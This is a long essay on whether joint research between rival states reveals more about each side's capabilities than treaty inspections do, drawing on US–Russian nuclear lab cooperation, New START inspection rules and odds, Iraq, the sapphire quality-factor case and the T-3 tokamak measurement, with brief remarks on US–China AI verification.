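# Joint Scientific Work Between Rivals as an Informal Way to Verify Capabilities

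## The claim and the terms it uses

Joint scientific work between rivals is research or engineering that scientists from competing states do together, usually on a problem that worries both governments. It also lets each side see more of what the other can do, which is partly why governments have sometimes wanted it. In March 1996 US President Bill Clinton issued a directive, PDD/NSC-47, on cooperating with Russia to keep nuclear stockpiles safe and monitor a nuclear test ban. One of his four reasons was to "further our understanding of Russia's nuclear weapons program", according to Irvin Lindemuth, a former Los Alamos official who quoted the directive in *A Nuanced Approach to Nuclear Weapons Analysis* (2010), a set of letters to the *Nonproliferation Review*.

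*U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, argues that Washington kept some channels open in earlier rivalries where "visibility into the rival's capabilities" was worth having, and that the decline of research with China now leaves it more exposed to surprise. A bolder claim is that scientists who work beside a rival's scientists learn more about that rival than inspectors learn under a treaty. If so, governments could get a good part of what an inspection treaty offers without negotiating one. Whether the bolder claim is true depends largely on what "learn about a rival" means.

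### Five kinds of capability

Capability means what a state or organisation can actually do. The word covers several things, and a method that reveals one may be useless for another.

Stocks of equipment, such as missiles, warheads, centrifuges and computer chips, are the simplest capabilities to verify because outsiders with access can count them. Under START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could check that a deployed missile carried no more than the permitted number of re-entry vehicles (the parts that bring warheads back through the atmosphere).

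A count gives little idea of performance, meaning how well the equipment works. In the early 1980s the US Air Force read about a Soviet generator that used explosives to compress a magnetic field and release a very large pulse of energy. Impressed by the reported figures, it asked Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first US nuclear weapons, to build a copy. The Los Alamos physicist Max Fowler told the story in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table in Los Alamos Science of scientists who had dealt with the Soviet laboratories. The copy did better than the Soviet papers reported in one respect and worse in another, and Fowler was interested in the worse result.

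A shortfall like that has at least two possible causes. The Soviet designer, Alexander Pavlovskii, may have overstated his results, or the Americans may have lacked a skill that his team had. Skill is therefore itself a kind of capability. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully write down.

The state of a programme means whether it has money, staff and direction, and whether it is growing or falling apart. A country can own excellent weapons while losing the people who look after them. In the *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a collection of accounts by US and Russian nuclear scientists, Hecker (2023) recalls that as director of Los Alamos in the 1990s, he worried less about a Russian attack than about weapons, material or expertise leaking out of a Russian nuclear complex that had run out of money.

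Hidden or unreleased work is the hardest to see. Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, a closed city that Soviet maps left out, where Soviet scientists built their first atomic bomb. Abroad, he and his colleagues passed as staff of the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian reactor institute in Moscow. Fowler first came across Pavlovskii's name in 1965, met him in 1982 and became his friend, but learned where he worked only in 1989. In AI, the equivalent is a model that a company has trained and kept to itself.

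### Compliance and intent

Compliance means keeping to an agreed limit, and it can be clear even when a party's capability is not. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. If a monitor measures a test at 120 kilotons, the monitor knows that the test complied but still knows little about how compact or reliable the device was.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical US–China agreement under which each side would declare any AI training run that used more than a set amount of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Daley describes what the agreement would control as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Training methods improve, so a developer could stay under the threshold and still reach the capability the negotiators had in mind when they set it.

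Arms control specialists normally use "verification" only for checking compliance. A panel of government experts, in a report to the United Nations (2007), defined it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Joint research usually involves no limit on what the partners may build, so there is nothing to verify in this strict sense. "Verifying capabilities" through joint work has a looser meaning, which is checking one's beliefs about a rival's abilities against what the rival does in one's presence.

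Intent, meaning what a rival plans to do with its capability, is a separate question. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a treaty with good enough monitoring lets governments set this question aside, because the monitoring would reveal any cheating at once. Joint work offers no such protection. It can create what Hecker calls "a reservoir of trust and good will" between the two scientific communities, but scientists do not decide what their governments do. By Hecker's account, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014.

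### Inspection, joint work and their neighbours

Formal inspection is access that an agreement grants so that outsiders can check declarations or limits. The agreement fixes the rights, procedures and places. The arms control lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security* distinguishes routine inspections, which recur at declared sites; short-notice inspections, which come at unpredictable times; and challenge inspections, which a party or the verifying body requests when it suspects a violation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each superpower could continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's production facilities for up to 13 years. Many agreements also provide for managed access, which lets a visitor check one thing while the host shields others.

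Governments bargain hard over such rights. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

In joint work, rivals' scientists carry out a shared technical task in the same place over weeks or years. The shared task distinguishes it from other long stays, such as those 13 years at the factory gate. At a conference in 1989, Vladimir Chernyshev, another Arzamas-16 scientist, suggested to American physicists that one day they might design the load for an experiment while his side supplied the generator. Pulsed power, the field that includes such generators, later made up most of the scientific work between Los Alamos and Arzamas-16. Designing a load requires knowing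 roughly what the generator will deliver, and everyone at the experiment finds out whether it does. By contrast, the Los Alamos team a few years earlier had to rely on its copy and its published figures.

Such work is informal only in that no verification treaty governs it. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* stresses that weapons scientists could not have begun cooperating without explicit permission from their governments.

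A one-off visit involves much less than joint work. Hecker (2017) recalled landing in Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, on 23 February 1992 with five colleagues from the two main US weapons design laboratories. They toured the birthplace of the Soviet bomb, but on a tour the hosts set the itinerary and the guests have no work of their own to do. Official talks may involve no technical site at all. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the plan for the US–China dialogue on AI was to share testing methods and create an alert channel for serious incidents. Officials can do both without their engineers running any tests together.

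Intelligence gathering doesn't need the other side's consent. It includes spies, intercepted communications and overhead imagery, and it continued throughout the contacts between Fowler and Pavlovskii. US intelligence had followed the Soviet work on strong magnetic fields and knew that the effort had become fairly large in the early 1960s. It also knew the name Arzamas-16. But intelligence gathering and scientific contact overlap. Fowler said cheerfully that he and Pavlovskii were each "trying to get information from the other."

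### The argument in five premises

The claim that joint work beats inspection as a source of knowledge about a rival rests on five premises:

1. Joint work exposes things that formal inspection does not.
2. The host cannot easily stage or hide those things.
3. They bear on the capabilities that matter in the rivalry.
4. The knowledge reaches decision makers, who believe it.
5. What a side gains exceeds what it gives away.

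All five have to hold. The case sections test them on nuclear laboratories, space flight, fusion research, universities and AI. Even the early US–Russian contacts give some reason for caution.

Staging is one possible problem. CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, a Stanford University account of Hecker's views, reports that the Americans became very confident in Russian technical abilities as they toured the laboratories, and that the Russians were proud of their work and wanted the Americans to see it. The confidence may have been entirely justified, but a host who is eager to impress will choose what to show. Pavlovskii maintained his cover story with Fowler through seven years of friendly meetings. Those meetings were conferences rather than joint work, though, and a false address might have been harder to maintain during a shared experiment.

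Relevance is a problem because governments tend to steer joint projects away from their most sensitive subjects. Work under the 1996 directive had to remain unclassified and could have no direct application to weapon design. Partners in such a project have to infer what they can about the forbidden subject from work on neighbouring ones, for example from the quality of the other side's scientists or the condition of their equipment.

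Even good information can stop with the scientist who receives it. In June 1989 Pavlovskii sent Fowler a letter proposing a joint programme of experiments on very strong magnetic fields. Pavlovskii was at the centre of the Soviet weapons complex, so his proposal was a striking sign of what that complex might now permit. Fowler took the letter back to Los Alamos, where "there was no way to respond". When asked later, he said he had "not really" taken such offers seriously at the time.

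The hardest premise to establish may be that each side gains enough to justify what it reveals, because the more the work reveals, the more each side can lose. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access good enough to prove compliance often reveals other things that would help an opponent in a war or an arms race. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have verified broad limits on arms because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. Joint work that revealed more than inspection would presumably raise the same fear more strongly, and a government that didn't judge the exchange worthwhile would end it.

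Hecker maintains that the US–Russian work compromised neither side's national security information. He knew the programme as well as anyone, but he also led it, so his judgement needs support from people with less at stake. For AI, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that even safety research could advance a rival's capabilities or give it sensitive information.

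### Lower bounds

Joint work mostly reveals a lower bound on a rival's capabilities, meaning that the rival can do at least what it has shown. For example, a team that produces a record magnetic field in front of its guests can produce that field, unless it rigged the demonstration, but it may also have a better generator that the guests haven't seen.

Coe and Vaynman build a similar asymmetry into their mathematical model of arms control. When a state is secretly arming, its opponent receives a signal of this with probability τ, which is higher if the state has opened itself to monitoring. No signal ever comes when the state is not arming, so a signal proves that it is. Silence is only weak evidence that it is not. If the opponent initially puts the probability of arming at *p* and then sees nothing, Bayes' rule lowers it to *p*(1 − τ)/(1 − *p*τ). Starting from even odds, silence lowers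 the probability to about 29% if the chance of detection is 60%, but only to 44% if it is 20%. When the host wants to conceal a programme, scientists on a shared project are likely to have a chance of detecting it nearer 20%, since they mostly see the project.

Seeing a rival perform well gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. How much this matters depends on what a government fears. In the 1990s Americans feared Russian weakness, including unpaid staff, poor security and neglected weapons. Evidence that Russian specialists were at least competent and careful partly answered that fear, and Hecker reports that each side gained confidence in the safety and security of the other's stockpile. In an arms race the fear is usually of hidden strength, and the same holds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A government that wants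 to know whether a rival has something better than it has shown needs an upper bound.

Inspectors face this difficulty as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, at first mainly accounted for material that states had declared. Concerns about clandestine work in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led it to review that approach in 1993. It then sought more information and wider access to sites so that it could look for undeclared activities.

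## What formal inspection shows and what it misses

Arms inspectors usually start with the host's declaration of what it has and where, then check whether it is true. Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked this way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles. New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

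### From declaration to dispute

Under New START, each side updated its data twice a year, down to the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, the sides sent each other notices. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, its side had to notify the other within five days. Each side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, which helped foreign satellites track it. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's explanation of the treaty for the Senate, sets out these rules.

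The declarations followed counting rules that did not always match what a country could do. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. Warheads in storage did not count. A country could therefore comply with the limit of 1,550 warheads while owning many more.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at places such as storage depots and repair shops. By October of the second treaty year, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to the table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for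 the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the five after that.

A New START team landed at one of two agreed airports. The host had seen the inspectors' names beforehand and could object only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal indictment or an earlier expulsion. Its escorts checked that the team's equipment could do nothing beyond the inspection. The team leader normally named the base in writing within four hours of landing, so the host had little time to rearrange anything there. The host then had to say how many weapons were present. If more than half of a base's land-based missiles were away, the team could pick another site or fly home without using up one of its country's 18 visits.

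At the base, the host first declared how many re-entry vehicles sat on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that the host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as each had its own cover. The inspectors might therefore see only shrouded shapes. If the host said that one of the objects was ballast or a decoy, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

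This crude-sounding method was more exact than the one under START I, which assigned every missile of a given type the same number of warheads regardless of how many it carried. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States had over 5,900 deployed warheads under the old rule in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

Some inspectors measure rather than count, as when they estimate the yield of a nuclear test. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had to monitor a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that US officials devised a sensor for the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

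If the two sides disagreed about what an inspection had found, they could take the matter to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. It was supposed to meet at least twice a year, and a government had 15 days to answer a request for a session. But the commission consisted of the two governments and had no outside judge, so either could stop its work by staying away.

### The halt and the expiry

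New START inspections stopped at the height of the pandemic, and Kelemen (2023), in *U.S. says Russia is violating nuclear treaty New START*, reported that they had still not resumed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that November, and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. Russia also stopped sending data, and Washington then withheld its own.

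The halt in inspections gives some idea of what they had added to satellite monitoring. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites and other intelligence could apparently rule out a big build-up but not a few extra warheads on existing missiles. The Department conceded that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, and it did not find that Russia's violations threatened US security.

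New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but a US official denied any "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the treaty's limits, according to *State Department Official*, a report on Antiwar.com. Russia had offered to keep the limits. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and by August there was no dialogue at all, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

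On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and US presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) sets no limits on weapons and does not provide for inspections. A day later the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). For now, American and Russian inspectors have no treaty right to count the other country's long-range missiles.

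### The odds of finding a violation

Even when inspections run smoothly, inspectors see only a sample. Suppose that a country declares *N* sites, that *k* of them contain a violation, and that inspectors visit *n* sites chosen at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) ways to choose the sites, of which C(*N* − *k*, *n*) avoid every violation. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

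If five of 100 declared sites contain violations and inspectors visit 18 sites, the chance of missing all five is (82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 36%. The inspectors have about a 64% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one site contains a violation, the chance of finding it is 18%.

Repeated inspections make detection more likely. If the five violations stay where they are and the inspectors draw a fresh sample the next year, the chance of catching at least one over the two years rises to about 87%. A government considering cheating therefore has to consider every future visit as well as the next one. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START negotiations, emphasized this deterrent effect in Senate testimony, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

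The formula assumes that inspectors always notice a violation at a site they visit. If they notice only half the time, the 64% drops to about 38%. The odds also depend on what inspectors sample. New START inspectors could check the warheads on at most ten missiles a year, one at each Type One inspection. If 25 missiles out of 500 carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of finding one. Inspectors can improve these odds by using satellite images and the other side's notices to decide where to go.

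Inspectors cannot find a violation somewhere else by changing which declared sites they visit, because *k* counts only violations at declared sites. If the only illegal workshop is in an undeclared 101st building, *k* is zero, the fraction equals one and P is zero, even if the inspectors visit all 100 declared sites.

Russia's breach of the INF Treaty shows the related problem of having no inspections at all. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s and was flight-testing it from 2008. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014.

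Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, adds that Russia consistently complied with its strategic arms treaties over the post-Cold War period. Inspections continued under START I and then New START, but they may not explain this compliance. Russia was openly trying to end or change the INF Treaty by 2004 at the latest, so it may have complied with the strategic treaties because it preferred their limits. It is also unclear whether inspectors at the old INF sites would have found a missile developed elsewhere.

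### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq is the classic case of inspectors missing an undeclared programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons while the International Atomic Energy Agency was checking its declared nuclear material. US intelligence also missed the extent of the programme.

After the war, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 687 of April 1991 that Iraq give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The resolution created a special commission, UNSCOM, which worked alongside the Agency and had much wider rights of access. The change had quick results. In June, inspectors caught Iraqi trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents on the weapons programme, and Iraq held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused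 to return them.

Inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, but they still needed to know where to look, and Iraq went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of what remained hidden to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in 1995 after a family quarrel.

In 2002 US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, believing Iraq was so good at hiding things that the lack of evidence didn't surprise them. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Inspectors had found a great deal of what existed, but they could not convince Washington that nothing was left.

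### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off between proving compliance and staying secure to explain why Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors if it had stopped its programmes. Their model expresses this trade-off as two requirements.

The first is that monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. In their model this is so when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm secretly succeeds in a given period, and τ is again the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the deal, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after being caught. The cost of arming is *k* (no longer a number of sites), and δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The faster the cheat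 could arm, and the more the weapons would change the balance of power, the higher τ has to be.

The host's safety also limits how much access it can allow. Beyond some level, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the lowest τ that deters cheating is no higher than the highest τ that is safe for the host. The model implies that rivals could always find a deal if access revealed nothing of military use.

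In Iraq the two requirements conflicted. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request might endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman cite the political scientist Gregory Koblentz's finding that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

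This is good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without it, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have made that harder. They also cite the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, as proof that sufficiently thorough inspection was feasible. But a foreign army had already conquered Iraq when the Group worked there, and no government would accept that as a condition of a deal.

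The trade-off can also be less severe than it first looks. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and US officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited American factories working on stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the negotiators settled for much narrower access, including the single factory gate with its sensor. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

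Coe and Vaynman themselves use the INF talks to show that better procedures can save a deal. They also suggest having a neutral third party carry out inspections and report only whether the host had complied, which would in principle remove the problem. But UNSCOM was supposed to be such a third party in Iraq, and the CIA's use of its inspections gave Saddam good reason not to trust it.

### Why governments still want inspectors

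One argument for inspection is that a treaty gives inspectors a legal right to visit sites, whereas scientists on a joint project go where the host invites them. Under New START, the host could temporarily exempt a site from inspection only in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster or an ongoing military operation, and had to explain why.

Declarations also give inspectors specific claims to test. If the host has declared four warheads on a missile and inspectors find a fifth, the declaration is false. A visiting physicist who notices an unexpected machine in a partner's laboratory learns something too, but the partner has broken no promise by owning it.

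When a state breaks a fixed rule, other governments can confront it publicly. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of a treaty on missile defences. Moscow let a congressional delegation and US government experts visit sites connected with the dispute, but as voluntary visits rather than treaty inspections. Washington refused to conclude new strategic treaties until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally admitted "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviets had begun dismantling the radar. Secret intelligence is harder to use publicly because publishing it can expose the source. Russia, for example, denied that its new cruise missile broke the INF Treaty.

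A treaty makes a refusal informative. A laboratory that cancels a joint experiment may have run out of money, but a government that turns away inspectors it agreed to admit is breaking its word. How much the refusal reveals depends on how often an innocent government would also refuse. Suppose the probability of cheating is initially 50%, and a cheat would refuse 90% of the time. If an honest government would refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. If an honest government that feared a coup would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises it to only about 53%. Senior US officials treated Iraq's obstruction as if the first case applied, when the second was probably closer to the truth.

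### Skill and the quality of work

The rules that make inspection acceptable also keep inspectors from learning much about how capable the other side is. New START allowed covers and equipment checks so that inspectors could confirm a number without learning design secrets. They could verify that a missile carried four re-entry vehicles without learning whether the warheads would work or whether the people who maintained them were competent. Counting a company's AI chips would likewise not show how well its engineers use them.

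New START went a little further by requiring each side to exhibit new types of missile and let the other confirm their technical characteristics. The two governments could also exchange telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, from an agreed number of test launches. Telemetry is evidence of how a finished missile performs, but it gives little sign of how many failures came before or whether the same team could design a better one.

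By the late 1990s Iraq's weapons programmes had stopped, but the country still had the specialists it would have needed to rebuild them. An inspector who counted only weapons and equipment would have missed these people. Inspectors could ask to interview them, but a scientist who feared the government had good reason to say as little as possible.

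## How working side by side exposes a rival's skill

Scientists often fail to repeat an experiment from another laboratory's published description, even an honest one, partly because they lack tacit knowledge. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced this idea in the 1950s. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not or cannot set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions.

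Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, listed five kinds of knowledge that pass between laboratories when scientists work side by side. Concealed knowledge consists of tricks that a scientist keeps back or that a journal has no room to print. Mismatched salience arises because a hard experiment has many details that might matter, so the expert doesn't think to mention the one that the newcomer is getting wrong, and the newcomer doesn't think to ask. Ostensive knowledge is what people can show but not describe, such as how much care to take with a clamp. Unrecognized knowledge consists of habits that an expert doesn't know are important and that a visitor may pick up without noticing. Uncognizable knowledge is what people use without knowing how, as when they speak their native language grammatically.

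A government that watches a rival mostly wants to know whether a skill exists, which is easier to find out than how it spreads, the question Collins studied. A violinist can recognise a better violinist within minutes and still be unable to play like her. But experience helps people recognise skill, so a fellow specialist may see things in a laboratory that an official would miss.

### The quality factor of sapphire

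A crystal can ring like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, expresses how slowly the ringing dies away. The crystal loses a fraction of about 2π/Q of its energy in each vibration. The size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time

t = Q / (π*f*)

where *f* is the number of vibrations per second. The small sapphire crystals in Collins's study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, a crystal with a Q of 4 × 10⁸ takes about 53 minutes to fade to 37%, and one with a Q of 5 × 10⁷ takes less than seven.

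For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs for sapphire as high as 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had got past about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. These groups were interested in sapphire because gravitational-wave detectors need mirrors with a very high Q. Some Western scientists came to doubt the Moscow figures. One told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a great deal of "black magic".

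To measure Q, the experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber and use an electric field to make it vibrate. Then they switch off the field and follow the decay with a laser. Energy also leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(other losses)

If the crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ but the other losses alone would limit the reading to 5 × 10⁷, the measured Q is only about 4.4 × 10⁷. Poor technique can therefore make an excellent crystal look mediocre, but honest mistakes seldom do the reverse. Collins adds that cheating would be very easy, for example by putting a false time scale on the decay chart.

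In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls "Chekhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not achieve a high Q in either week. If an inspector had demanded a demonstration then, the Moscow group would have failed, although its claim was true.

Yet the Glasgow physicists believed the claim after a few days in Moscow. Their leader, whom Collins calls "Donald", said that Chekhov would suggest a small change to the apparatus and the reading would improve. Chekhov would also warn that another change would make things worse, "and, right enough", it did. A run of correct predictions like this is evidence of skill, even without the final result.

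Donald's other reason was that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't". This is much weaker evidence. Chekhov had left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to reach 10⁸, but the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks and got no further than about 2 × 10⁷. When they told Chekhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. Donald still did not doubt him. Donald turned out to be right, but a team so ready to forgive failures would also have been slow to spot a fraud.

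Chekhov returned in June 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a week's work the group measured a Q of over 10⁸. It got a similar result with a crystal grown in America. By September, a Glasgow physicist who had attended Chekhov's visits had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### What the visitors saw

Much of what the Glasgow group learned concerned failed runs, which published papers usually leave out. The group had tended to accept a value of Q once several runs agreed on it, but this agreement gave them false confidence, because the same hidden loss can spoil every run in the same way. Chekhov would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed such a value. By watching him, the group learned how far to trust both his error bars and their own.

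They also saw how he saved time. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Chekhov halved this by accepting a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs. He hung his crystals on very short threads, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in a book by the Moscow group showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic.

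Some of the skill was improvisation. The book explained that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important at the point where the thread touched the crystal, but it could not give the right amount because the experimenters judged that by eye. Chekhov sometimes greased a fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their laboratory notebook.

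Working together also showed who could solve problems. Braginsky was well known in Moscow, and Western physicists had already heard of him through the American theorist Kip Thorne, but it was Chekhov who got the apparatus to work in Glasgow. Such knowledge would help a government judge how much a rival programme depended on a few people, and it would be hard to get from a list of publications.

Repeatability is perhaps the most valuable thing a partner can see. Collins suggests that scientists should report how many attempts a result took. In his invented example, a laboratory first needs about 165 runs of around a day each, but later gets most new results in about seven runs of two hours each. It could publish the same quality factor (Q) at either stage, but could produce the result routinely only at the later one, and a colleague at the bench would know which stage it had reached.

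In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian measurement independently, using tungsten wire. Joint work seems to have made the skill quicker to recognise and acquire, but it was apparently not the only way to learn it.

### The T-3 tokamak

In an earlier and more famous case, visitors to Moscow brought home a fusion measurement that persuaded people who had never met the hosts. Fusion is the merging of light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. It requires a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and a practical reactor needs one at around 100 million degrees. In the 1960s the Americans favoured the stellarator, which holds the plasma with magnetic fields from external coils. The Soviet alternative was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the field.

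In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, told a conference in Novosibirsk that tokamaks at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute had heated plasma above 10 million degrees and held it for 10 to 20 milliseconds. According to *August 1968*, a history by the international fusion project ITER, the Princeton stellarator had never heated plasma above one million degrees or held it for more than one millisecond.

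Melvin Gottlieb, who directed the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that the Soviet result was impossible. He thought the Soviet team had measured "runaway" electrons, a minority that the machine's electric field accelerates to very high speeds. Enough of them can make a cool plasma register as hot on an instrument that responds to its total energy. Smirnov (2009) recalls in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* that Gottlieb's predecessor, Lyman Spitzer, had already rejected the Soviet methods of measuring temperature.

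The temperature also mattered for theory. Many physicists believed that plasma in doughnut-shaped machines obeyed Bohm's formula, which makes the confinement time proportional to *B*/*T*, the magnetic field divided by the electron temperature. Hotter plasma would escape faster, which was discouraging for reactor design. Artsimovich's group reported confinement 30 times longer than the formula allowed. If the plasma had really been ten times cooler, the same confinement time would have been only three times the Bohm value.

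The Soviet physicists tried to answer the doubts themselves. *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* (Tuck and Lubkin, June 1969) reported that they had measured the temperature of the plasma's nuclei, which were cooler than its electrons, in two ways. The energy of escaping atoms gave about 4.5 million degrees, and a count of neutrons from fusion reactions gave about 5 million, each with an error of 10%. But both measurements came from the group whose competence was in question.

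Artsimovich had meanwhile invited Sebastian "Bas" Pease, the director of Britain's Culham fusion laboratory, to send a team with its own equipment. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* names its members as Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, Derek Robinson and a technician, Harry Jones. They set up at the Kurchatov in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of apparatus for laser scattering, also called Thomson scattering.

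In this technique, a laser pulse passes through the plasma and the electrons scatter a little of its light. The electrons' motion shifts the wavelength of that light through the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. At 10 million degrees, a typical electron moves at about 6% of the speed of light, so the laser's single colour spreads into a band. The band's width grows with the square root of the temperature, so a plasma at 10 million degrees produces a band about 3.2 times as wide as one at a million degrees. The intensity of the scattered light gives the density of the electrons, as the Energy Encyclopedia explains. A few runaway electrons cannot make a cooler plasma look hot, because they add only a little light at the far edges and leave the main band narrow.

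Installing the equipment took months. The British had to open the machine to fit windows and line up a laser from the basement, where the floor shook because the sand beneath the concrete had sunk and huge flywheel generators were running nearby. ITER quotes Forrest as recalling that nerves "were getting frayed" as the hosts became impatient. The hosts were also listening to their guests at home. ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* recounts that Robinson and his wife, Marion, remarked over breakfast that a kitchen bulb had burnt out, and someone had replaced it by the time she returned from shopping.

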